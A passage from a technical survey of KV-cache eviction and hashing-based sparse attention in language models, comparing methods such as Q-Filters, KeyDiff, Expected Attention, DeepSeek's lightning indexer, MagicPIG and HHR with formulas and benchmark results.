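Deleting the half of the cache with the longest keys did not affect perplexity on Wikipedia text for Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B or Gemma. A long-text version of Llama-2-7B found a hidden sentence 99% of the time with half of its cache left, and recalled a hidden passkey every time with only a tenth left. Keeping the longest keys instead brought accuracy on both tests to zero or nearly zero, which was worse than deleting tokens at random.

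Part of this contrast may come from the attention sinks alone. Keeping low-norm keys preserves the sinks, while keeping high-norm keys deletes them, which can ruin the model's output regardless of what else is in the cache. Random deletion often removes them too. A fairer comparison would keep the sinks in every condition.

Later tests were much less favourable:

- Devoto, Jeblick and Jégou tested the rule on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, while a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model wrote its solutions. Accuracy fell from 57% to 32% with a quarter of the cache. Keeping only the first and most recent tokens gave 51%.
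- *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (2025) found the rule much worse than other methods at following instructions. It tended to keep the earlier instructions in a prompt.
- Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *How Query Visibility Changes KV-Cache Compression Rankings*, deleted 90% of the cache of Qwen2.5-7B before the model received the question. On retrieval tasks, its score fell from 0.993 to 0.003.

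Papers also disagree about which keys the rule favours. The original rule favours keys with small norms, but *Rethinking KV Cache Eviction via a Unified Information-Theoretic Objective* (2026) describes it as favouring keys with large norms.

Many newer models leave the rule little to work with, because they normalise queries and keys before comparing them. *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) gives the common form, which, apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero, is

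$$\hat{k} = \frac{k \odot \gamma}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_{i} k_i^2}}$$

where $\gamma$ is a learned vector that is the same for every token. If all its entries were equal, every key would have exactly the same length and the rule couldn't rank tokens at all. With unequal entries, the lengths still vary, but only because the keys point in different directions.

### Projecting keys on the average query

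Godey and colleagues replace the key's length with its projection on the direction that the queries share. Averaged over queries, a key's score is simply its dot product with the average query:

$$\mathbb{E}[q \cdot k] = \mathbb{E}[q] \cdot k \approx \kappa\,(u \cdot k)$$

Here $u$ is a vector of length 1 in the shared direction and $\kappa$ is a positive constant for the head. The Q-Filters method estimates $u$ once per model from about 3,000 queries per head, then deletes the tokens with the lowest $u \cdot k$. Key length is a cruder form of the same estimate because it ignores differences in the angle between each key and $u$. In most heads of Llama-3.2-1B, the projection $u \cdot k$ correlated noticeably better with attention than key length did.

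Q-Filters also performed better when the cache was compressed. On Ruler texts of 4,096 tokens, with an eighth of the cache left, Llama-3.1-70B averaged 56.1 with Q-Filters, 50.5 with SnapKV and 31.3 with the key-norm rule. The advantage was less clear for Qwen2.5-7B, which adds a bias to its queries and keys. Early experiments with OLMo-2 failed, and Godey and colleagues attribute this to the model's normalisation of queries and keys.

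Because the direction is the same for every text, Q-Filters can't adjust to a particular document's queries. It can identify tokens that usually get little attention from a head, but it can't predict which of them will matter for the next question.

### Keys unlike the average key

KeyDiff doesn't need sample queries. It scores each token by how little its key resembles the average key in the cache, $\bar{k}$:

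$$\text{score}(j) = -\cos(k_j, \bar{k})$$

If the average key points away from the queries, a key that differs from the average may point towards them. Park and colleagues prove one direction of this argument. Let $\alpha$ be the cosine between a query and the average key, and $\beta$ the cosine between the same query and some key $k$. If $\alpha$ is negative and $\beta$ positive, their limit can be written as

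$$\cos(k, \bar{k}) \le 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(\beta - \alpha)^2$$

With $\alpha = -0.8$ and $\beta = 0.6$, the cosine can't exceed 0.02, so a key that matches the query can't be very similar to the average key. KeyDiff relies on the converse, that unusual keys match the queries. The theorem doesn't establish this, because a key can differ from the average in a direction that no query uses. KeyDiff can also waste space on duplicates, since two identical unusual keys both score highly.

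With a cache of 8,000 tokens, KeyDiff lowered the LongBench scores of Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B by at most 0.04%. This setting is easy because nearly half of the prompts fit in the cache without any deletion. With 6,000 tokens, the scores fell by up to 1.5%.

### Expected Attention

Q-Filters uses only the average query, but queries also vary. Devoto, Jeblick and Jégou model them as draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean $m$ and covariance $S$, which they estimate from the model's activations. For a fixed key $k$, the scaled score $q \cdot k/\sqrt{d}$ is then also Gaussian:

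$$\frac{q \cdot k}{\sqrt{d}} \sim \mathcal{N}\Big(\frac{m \cdot k}{\sqrt{d}},\; \frac{k^\top S\,k}{d}\Big)$$

The exponential of a Gaussian variable has an average of $\exp(\text{mean} + \text{variance}/2)$. The expected numerator of the softmax is therefore

$$\hat{z}_j = \mathbb{E}\big[e^{q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}\big] = \exp\Big(\frac{m \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + \frac{k_j^\top S\,k_j}{2d}\Big)$$

Dividing by the sum over all tokens gives an estimated attention weight $\hat{a}_j = \hat{z}_j/\sum_n \hat{z}_n$. The final score scales it by the value norm:

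$$\text{score}(j) = (\hat{a}_j + \epsilon)\,\|v_j\|$$

The method uses the raw value vector because projecting it brought only a minor improvement and took much more memory. The tested models rotate queries according to position, so the method averages the rotation over the next 512 positions.

The variance term gives more weight to tokens that receive little attention from most queries but a lot from a few. Suppose two keys have an average score of 0, but one always scores 0 while the other's score has a standard deviation of 3. Q-Filters would rank them equally, but their expected exponentials are 1 and $e^{4.5}$, or about 90.

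The estimate can also be too high. Half of that 90 comes from the roughly one query in 740 that scores above 9. In a real softmax, the token's weight for such a query can't exceed 1, however large the exponential. Expected Attention averages the numerator and the denominator separately, so it never applies this cap to individual queries.

The constant $\epsilon$, which was 0.02 in nearly all the experiments, has a larger effect than its size suggests. In a text of 4,000 tokens, the average attention weight is 0.00025, which is 80 times smaller, so the score of a typical token is almost exactly $0.02\,\|v_j\|$. The ranking of most tokens then depends on the value norm, and the attention estimate mainly raises the scores of the few tokens predicted to receive large weights. This makes it hard to tell how much of the method's success comes from predicting future queries.

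The Gaussian assumption looks reasonable. Queries in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-12B had roughly Gaussian distributions, apart from a few outliers. Statistics from the first 1,000 tokens of a text gave estimates that correlated strongly with attention over 5,000 tokens. The estimate helps only if later queries resemble the earlier ones.

These are Devoto, Jeblick and Jégou's LongBench averages with half of the cache deleted before the question arrives:

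| Model | Full cache | Expected Attention | TOVA | KeyDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.42 | 47.91 | 44.13 | 46.90 |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.63 | 50.10 | 46.49 | 40.08 |
| Gemma3-12B | 51.04 | 47.51 | 50.70 | 42.15 |

KeyDiff does well only on Llama. Devoto, Jeblick and Jégou suggest this may be because the other two models normalise queries and keys. Losing the keys' lengths can't be the direct cause, because KeyDiff ignores length. If normalisation is responsible, it must have changed the keys' directions relative to one another during training.

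A higher average score after deleting part of the cache doesn't necessarily mean that the deletion improved the model. In *A Simple Plug-in for Improving Eviction-Based KV Cache Compression* (2026), deleting half of the cache with KeyDiff raised Llama-3.1-8B's LongBench average from 45.69 to 46.15. But the score on one of the 16 tasks, TREC, rose from 29 to 64, while the average over the other 15 tasks fell from 46.8 to 45.0.

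### A comparison with very simple rules

Luo and colleagues tested whether such methods beat rules that cost almost nothing: deleting at random, keeping short keys, or keeping the first and most recent tokens. They used Ruler with three models, three types of task and four levels of compression, which makes 36 comparisons. The table shows how often each method beat the best of the three simple rules:

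| Method | Question hidden during compression | Question visible |
|---|---|---|
| KeyDiff | 31 of 36 | 33 of 36 |
| TOVA | 21 of 36 | 33 of 36 |
| Expected Attention | 14 of 36 | 15 of 36 |
| SnapKV | 13 of 36 | 25 of 36 |

SnapKV and TOVA gain a lot when the last queries in the prompt belong to the question. KeyDiff uses no queries and hardly changes.

Ruler also suits KeyDiff because the repetitive filler in Ruler's texts has similar keys, so a hidden fact stands out. Luo and colleagues correctly predicted that the advantage would shrink on more natural text. On LongBench, KeyDiff still beat the simple rules with two of the three models, but other methods matched or beat it.

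Expected Attention did much worse in Luo and colleagues' tests than in its developers' tests. The developers let more important heads keep more tokens, whereas Luo and colleagues used a uniform compression ratio. The developers also didn't test prompt compression against the rule of keeping the first and most recent tokens, which was usually the strongest of the three simple rules.

### Orthogonality to the sink

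*OrthoRank* (Shin, Oh and Oh, 2025) also ranks tokens by direction, but uses the ranking to decide which tokens a layer should process rather than which to delete. The layer leaves the vectors of skipped tokens unchanged but still computes their keys and values so that other tokens can attend to them.

The method starts from an observation about the normalised vectors that enter each attention layer. Once the sink has formed, its vector hardly changes from layer to layer, while the other tokens gradually turn towards it. Shin and colleagues define a token's importance as how fast its cosine with the sink could change. For a token vector $h_i$ and the sink's vector $h_0$, differentiating the cosine gives

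$$\Big\|\frac{\partial \cos(h_0,h_i)}{\partial h_i}\Big\|^2 = \frac{1-\cos^2(h_0,h_i)}{\|h_i\|^2}$$

The normalised vectors have about the same length, so the most important tokens are those closest to a right angle with the sink. The method picks the tokens with the smallest $|h_0 \cdot h_i|$.

Shin and colleagues tested one layer at a time, letting it process only a third of the tokens. In nearly every layer after the sink formed, choosing the most orthogonal tokens gave lower perplexity than choosing the least orthogonal or choosing at random. The full method also beat removing whole layers at the same overall saving. These tests support the ranking, but not necessarily the reason for it. A token pointing directly away from the sink gets an importance of zero, although it has the furthest to turn towards it. The score also concerns whether a token's own vector needs updating, not whether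 later tokens will need that token.

### Learned indexers

A model can also learn to predict its own attention. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a small component called the lightning indexer. It has its own queries and keys, and scores every earlier token $s$ for the current token $t$:

$$I_{ts} = \sum_{h} w_{th}\,\max\big(0,\; q^I_{th} \cdot k^I_s\big)$$

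The layer then computes ordinary attention over only the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores. The indexer takes much less compute than full attention because it has few heads and can use low-precision numbers. As in other sparse attention, the full cache stays in memory, so the method doesn't depend on predicting future queries.

To train the indexer, DeepSeek adds up each token's attention weights over all heads and rescales the totals to sum to 1. With $p_t$ for the result, the indexer minimises

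$$\mathcal{L}^I = \sum_t \text{KL}\big(p_t \,\|\, \text{softmax}(I_t)\big)$$

For the first 1,000 steps, only the indexer learns. The whole model then trains for 15,000 steps, or about 944 billion tokens, with attention limited to the tokens the indexer selects. The indexer still learns only to imitate attention over those tokens, while the rest of the model learns to predict text. The rest of the model therefore adapts to the indexer's choices, but the indexer gets no direct feedback on whether they improve predictions. DeepSeek reports no substantial loss compared with the preceding model, which used full attention. On an independent test of reasoning over long texts, the new version scored four points higher.

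Adding up the weights from all heads could hide a token that matters in only one head. In a layer with 100 heads, a token that gets a weight of 0.9 from one head and nothing from the others has a share of 0.9%. With 2,048 places this is rarely a problem, because at most 111 tokens can have a share of 0.9% or more.

Newer versions select groups of tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) merges neighbouring tokens into single cache entries before the indexer selects among them. According to *StreamIndex* (2026), each entry covers four tokens and the indexer selects 512 or 1,024 entries per query. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) reports that the smaller version, V4-Flash, uses the indexer in 21 of its 41 global attention layers and that the other 20 read a cache compressed 128 to 1. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) introduces a hierarchical indexer, and *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026)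 selects whole blocks. A high score in these designs doesn't show which token in the group caused it.

The indexer still has to score the entire preceding text for every query, as *ADIndex* (2026) notes, so its computation grows with the square of the text's length. *IndexCache* (2026) and *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) save computation by exploiting the overlap between layers' selections. *AttentionIndex* (2026) speeds up the search and measures success by how many of the indexer's top tokens it recovers, so it approximates the indexer, which itself approximates attention.

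*KVzap* (2026) trains a small network to predict a KVzip-style importance score from a token's vector alone, which avoids processing the text twice. It evicts every token that scores below a fixed threshold, so it keeps more of a dense text than of a repetitive one.

### When the estimate is right but attention is wrong

Apart from OrthoRank and KVzap, these methods all try to predict which tokens will receive attention. Their predictions can be wrong in different ways, but even a perfect prediction would have the same faults as attention weights. Only Expected Attention among them includes the value vectors, and it uses their length but not their direction. *LISA* (2026) shows these faults in two examples, where a learned indexer mostly selected recent tokens, along with punctuation and attention sinks.

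Common tests don't detect the problem, because they use attention as the standard. *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026) compares the tokens an indexer selects with the 2,048 tokens that get the most weight under full attention. The two sets overlapped by only 56% to 66%, but the selected tokens held 95% to 98% of the attention weight, so the missing tokens evidently had small weights.

High coverage is less reassuring when a sink holds most of the weight. The first token in Llama-3.1-8B receives 70.8% of the attention on average. With a sink that strong, a selection covering 95% of the weight would lose 17% of the attention on all other tokens, and one covering 98% would lose 7%. Those other tokens supply most of the content, because the sink's value vector is short. Comparing the layer's output with and without the skipped tokens would test the selection more directly.

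## Hashing: estimating similarity from a few bits

The key-norm rule uses the length of a key and ignores the angle between the key and the query. Hashing instead turns each vector into a short string of bits that records its approximate direction but not its length. A processor can compare two of these strings in a few operations, so a system can check every token in a long cache without loading the keys themselves.

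### Random hyperplanes

The standard method, SimHash, draws one random vector $w$ per bit. The bit is 1 if $w \cdot x \ge 0$ and 0 otherwise, so it records which side of a plane the vector $x$ lies on. A query and a key get different bits when the plane passes between them. Seen in the flat sheet that contains both vectors, the plane is a line through the origin, and all directions of that line are equally likely. If the vectors are at an angle $t$, a share $t/\pi$ of the lines separates them, so

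$$P(\text{same bit}) = 1 - \frac{t}{\pi}$$

The number of bits in which two codes differ, called the Hamming distance, therefore estimates the angle between their vectors. At 60 degrees, each bit differs with probability 1/3, so two 16-bit codes differ in 5.3 bits on average, with a standard deviation of 1.9. At 30 degrees, the average is 2.7 and the standard deviation is 1.5. The two distributions overlap, and about 17% of keys at 60 degrees from the query differ from it in three bits or fewer.

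A long text usually contains far more irrelevant keys than relevant ones, so a search with short codes can return mostly irrelevant keys. Suppose 100 keys lie at 30 degrees from the query and 10,000 at 60 degrees. With 16-bit codes, a search for keys whose codes differ from the query's by at most three bits would find about 73 of the near keys and about 1,660 of the far ones. With 1,024-bit codes, the near keys differ by 171 bits on average and the far ones by 341, with standard deviations of 12 and 15, so the search would almost never confuse the two groups. But a code that long takes half as much memory as a key of 128 16-bit numbers.

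### What the bits leave out

Making a key three times as long doesn't move it across any plane, so its code stays the same. If two keys are both at 60 degrees to the query and have attention scores of 3 and 1, each key's code differs from the query's in 5.3 of 16 bits on average, even though the longer key gets 7.4 times as much weight. The code also doesn't depend on the value vectors.

*HHR* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) plotted Hamming distances against attention scores and found errors in both directions. Some keys had codes close to the query's but low scores, and others had distant codes but high scores.

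A change to the vectors can restore the missing length. Chen, Sadhukhan and colleagues (2024), in *MagicPIG*, describe a standard one that adds an entry to every vector:

$$\bar{q} = (q,\, 0), \qquad \bar{k}_j = \Big(k_j,\, \sqrt{r^2 - \|k_j\|^2}\Big), \qquad r = \max_j \|k_j\|$$

The dot products don't change, because the query's new entry is 0. All the keys now have length $r$, so the angle alone determines their order. In the example, the longer key stays at 60 degrees and the shorter one moves to about 80, where 7.1 of 16 bits differ on average. A sevenfold difference in weight therefore becomes a difference of less than two bits, about one standard deviation. Chen, Sadhukhan and colleagues left this step out of their own system because it didn't improve accuracy.

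The same trick can bring in the value norm. Desai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *HashAttention*, start from the logarithm of value-weighted attention:

$$\log\big(\alpha_j\|v_j\|\big) = \frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + \log\|v_j\| - \log Z$$

Here $Z$ is the softmax's denominator, which is the same for every token. Appending 1 to the query and $\sqrt{d}\,\log\|v_j\|$ to each key therefore gives dot products that rank tokens by value-weighted attention. Desai and colleagues, however, hash only the keys in their experiments.

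### Reformer: hashing during training

*Reformer* (Kitaev, Kaiser and Levskaya, 2020) builds hashing into the transformer itself. The model projects each vector onto several random directions and assigns it to a bucket according to which projection is largest in absolute value and whether that projection is positive or negative. A token can attend only to tokens in its own bucket, so computation grows only slightly faster than the length of the text instead of with its square. Reformer uses the same vector as query and key and scales every key to length 1, which did no harm in the paper's tests. Because all keys have the same length, hashing loses no information about key length.

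Two similar vectors can still land in different buckets, so Reformer repeats the hashing with new directions. Kitaev and colleagues tested this with a one-layer model that had to copy a sequence of 511 symbols:

| Attention during training | Tested with 1 round | 4 rounds | 8 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52.5% | 92.5% | 94.8% |
| Hashed, 4 rounds | 91.9% | 99.9% | 100% |

A model trained with hashing evidently learns vectors that suit hashing. Later systems mostly add hashing to models that were trained without it, so their vectors are not adapted to it.

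### HashEvict: deleting tokens before computing attention

*HashEvict* (Liu, O'Halloran and colleagues, 2024) uses random-hyperplane codes to choose which token to evict from the cache. When the cache is full, it compares the current query's code with the code of every cached key. Before computing attention, it deletes the token whose key code has the largest Hamming distance from the query's and stores the new token in its place. It always keeps the first 4 and the latest 10 tokens. Like TOVA, it ranks tokens using a single query, so it can delete a token that is important for a later query.

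They ran Llama-3-8B on GSM8K and had GPT-4 rate the answers from 1 to 5 on four criteria. These are the averages, compared with 4.40 for the full cache:

| Cache kept | HashEvict | Key-norm rule | H2O |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.17 | 1.88 | 3.71 |
| 50% | 4.11 | 2.94 | 4.37 |
| 70% | 4.31 | 3.69 | 4.49 |
| 90% | 4.21 | 4.39 | 4.52 |

On medical exam questions, HashEvict's answers had much higher word overlap with the reference answers than H2O's. But H2O's overlap fell slightly as its cache grew from 30% to 90%, which suggests a problem with the H2O baseline. In a hidden-sentence test, HashEvict's accuracy dropped sharply once it kept only half of the cache.

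With half of the cache, Llama-3.1-8B processed news articles at about 20,500 tokens per second using HashEvict, compared with 14,000 using H2O. Generation speed was about the same with both methods.

It is less clear that the codes are responsible for the good answers. The correlation between attention and closeness in Hamming distance was only 0.20 with 8 bits and 0.38 with 32. Longer codes should have helped if estimating attention accurately were decisive, but with half of the cache the GPT-4 rating was 4.38 with 4 bits and 4.23 with 64. At that cache size, HashEvict and the key-norm rule also lost almost the same share of attention, 3.36% and 3.40%, despite the large gap in their ratings. Liu, O'Halloran and colleagues think HashEvict benefits from keeping tokens with medium as well as high attention. They didn't compare it with random deletion that protects the same 14 tokens, which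 would show how much the codes add.

### MagicPIG: sampling instead of selecting

MagicPIG keeps every token but uses hashing to choose a few for each query, and from those it estimates the output the head would produce from all of them. Chen, Sadhukhan and colleagues argue that this is better than keeping only the tokens with the most attention, because many small weights can add up. In some layers, the top 20% of tokens held only 70% to 80% of the attention.

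Suppose one token has a weight of 0.3 and a value of 1, while 700 others have a weight of 0.001 each and a value of 0. The true output is 0.3. If a system keeps the eight highest-weighted tokens and rescales their weights to sum to 1, the output is 0.98. If it instead draws eight tokens at random, with probabilities equal to their weights, and averages their values, the output is 0.3 on average, with a typical error of 0.16.

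The true weights are unknown in advance, so MagicPIG draws tokens by hash matches. It groups the bits into $L$ tables of $K$ bits each and selects a token if all $K$ bits match the query's in at least two tables. If each bit matches with probability $p$, the chance of selection is

$$u = 1 - (1-p^K)^L - L\,p^K(1-p^K)^{L-1}$$

With 150 tables of 10 bits, this is 74% for a key at 60 degrees, 15% at 75 degrees and 1% at 90 degrees. The system then computes the exact attention score $s_j$ of each selected token and corrects for its chance of selection. If $S$ is the set of selected tokens, the estimate is

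$$\hat{o} = \frac{\sum_{j \in S} e^{s_j}\, v_j / u_j}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{s_j} / u_j}$$

Key length therefore affects how much a selected token counts, but not whether the system selects it. A long key at a wide angle to the query is rarely sampled but counts heavily when it is, which makes the estimate noisy.

Hashing raw keys would fail because most keys lie in one narrow cone and most queries lie in another, pointing in nearly the opposite direction. MagicPIG therefore subtracts the average key from every key before hashing. This shifts all of a query's scores by the same amount, so its attention weights don't change. Without this step, queries matched fewer than 0.1% of the keys, and accuracy on hidden-sentence tests fell almost to zero.

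Chen, Sadhukhan and colleagues also considered value norms. When tokens are sampled directly, drawing them in proportion to attention weight times value norm gives the least noisy unbiased estimate, but it did worse on actual tasks. They suspect that the sink was sampled too rarely because its value vector is short. MagicPIG itself always includes the first 4 tokens and the most recent ones.

On Ruler texts of 16,000 to 96,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 88.7 with full attention. MagicPIG scored 86.4 with about 2% of the attention computation and 87.4 with 5%. Quest, a method that selects whole blocks of tokens, scored 82.1 with 10%. MagicPIG lost more on the reasoning benchmark GSM8K, where accuracy fell from 77.6% to 72.7% with 3% of the computation. But it beat exact selection of the top tokens by up to 3 and 8 points on two tasks that require counting words across a whole text.

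Another test separates the idea of sampling from the hashing that approximates it. On simple arithmetic problems hidden in 4,000 tokens of similar text, full attention solved 87.4%. Using about 2% of the tokens, sampling by the true attention weights solved 88.1%, exact selection of the top tokens 71.5% and MagicPIG 68.3%. These results support sampling, but approximating it with random hashes lost its whole advantage over exact selection. With 6% of the computation, MagicPIG solved 83.1%.

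The system keeps the cache and the hash tables in the computer's main memory. The tables alone take 14 GB for Llama-3.1-8B with 96,000 tokens. Moving the cache off the graphics processor leaves room to serve more requests at once, which contributes to throughput gains of 1.5 to 5 times.

### Learned codes

Random planes divide two narrow cones badly because most planes pass through neither. *Spotlight Attention* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the planes with curved boundaries that a small neural network learns. Training rewards the network for ranking the 2% of tokens with the most attention above the rest, regardless of the order within either group.

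Li and colleagues measured overlap as the number of tokens in both the selected and the true top set, divided by the number in either. In LLaMA2-7B, overlap was 0.17 with random planes and 0.41 with the learned codes, which means that the learned codes found about 58% of the true top tokens instead of 29%. Training flat planes raised overlap only to 0.20. Perplexity was 5.58 with full attention, 5.69 with the exact top 2%, 5.72 with the learned codes and 5.86 with random ones. Missing two fifths of the top tokens therefore raised perplexity by only 0.03, presumably because most of those tokens had small weights. Li and colleagues report codes at least five times shorter than random hashing needs and up to three times the throughput of full attention.

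HashAttention trains separate networks to produce 32-bit codes for queries and keys, so the two cones don't have to share one set of boundaries. Using a sixteenth of the tokens, Llama-3.1-8B lost 0.78 points on LongBench and 1.13 on Ruler. Codes trained on shorter texts didn't carry over well to longer ones. *HATA* (2025) also learns its codes, and adds penalties so that each bit is 1 about half the time and different bits carry different information. *DASH-KV* (2026) likewise treats attention as a search problem and applies deep hashing to the cache.

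Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Hashing-Based Attention via Binary Principal Components*, found a way to keep key length without training a network. Their method, BinaryPC, writes each key as a sum of shared vectors $p_m$, each with a plus or minus sign $h_{jm}$, and stores only the signs:

$$k_j \approx \sum_m h_{jm}\, p_m, \qquad q \cdot k_j \approx \sum_m h_{jm}\,(q \cdot p_m)$$

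Random planes give identical codes to two keys that point the same way, even if their lengths are 2 and 6. BinaryPC would first take out their average, 4, and then subtract or add 2, so their second bits differ. With 64-bit codes and 2% of the tokens, Llama-3.1-8B scored 43.21 on InfiniteBench, a set of long-text tasks, compared with 43.30 for full attention and 43.18 for MagicPIG. Yu and colleagues measured up to 3.56 times the generation throughput of FlashAttention.

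HHR combines two steps. It first discards whole blocks of tokens whose highest possible score is too low, using the smallest and largest value of each key entry in the block, so key length counts at this stage. It then applies a learned hash to the tokens that remain. In one head of Llama-3.1-8B, learning the hash raised the share of the top 10% of keys that it found from 31% to 48%. Liu, Zheng and colleagues compared several methods at a budget of 1.5% of the tokens:

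| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, LongBench | Llama-3.1-8B, Ruler | Qwen3-4B, LongBench | Qwen3-4B, Ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 47.51 | 85.89 | 46.10 | 84.67 |
| Exact top tokens | 47.44 | 84.44 | 45.98 | 78.28 |
| MagicPIG | 45.75 | 69.46 | 42.41 | 74.54 |
| HATA | 45.86 | 83.47 | 42.97 | 78.69 |
| HHR | 46.96 | 85.05 | 45.66 | 82.71 |

HHR generated text up to 3.3 times as fast as full attention at 128,000 tokens. MagicPIG's Ruler score for Llama was low, but its developers reported 88.9 at the same text length with about 2% of the computation, so differences in settings probably account for part of the gap.

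### What a match can support

HHR is trained to reproduce the exact ranking of tokens by attention, yet on Ruler it scored higher than that ranking with both models in the table, by more than 4 points with Qwen3-4B. Liu, Zheng and colleagues don't explain this. The tokens with the most attention were not the best ones to keep for those tasks, so a hash that recovered them perfectly would have scored lower than HHR.

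A match is a quick guess that a token will get a lot of attention from one query in one head. That is enough to decide which keys to load, because a wrong guess usually wastes only a little time or slightly reduces accuracy. But a match is poor evidence that the token mattered to the answer. In the three-token example, a perfect hash search would return A first, even though A's value vector works against the output. The lack of a match is weak evidence too, because a long key at a wide angle to the query can get a large weight even when its code is far from the query's.
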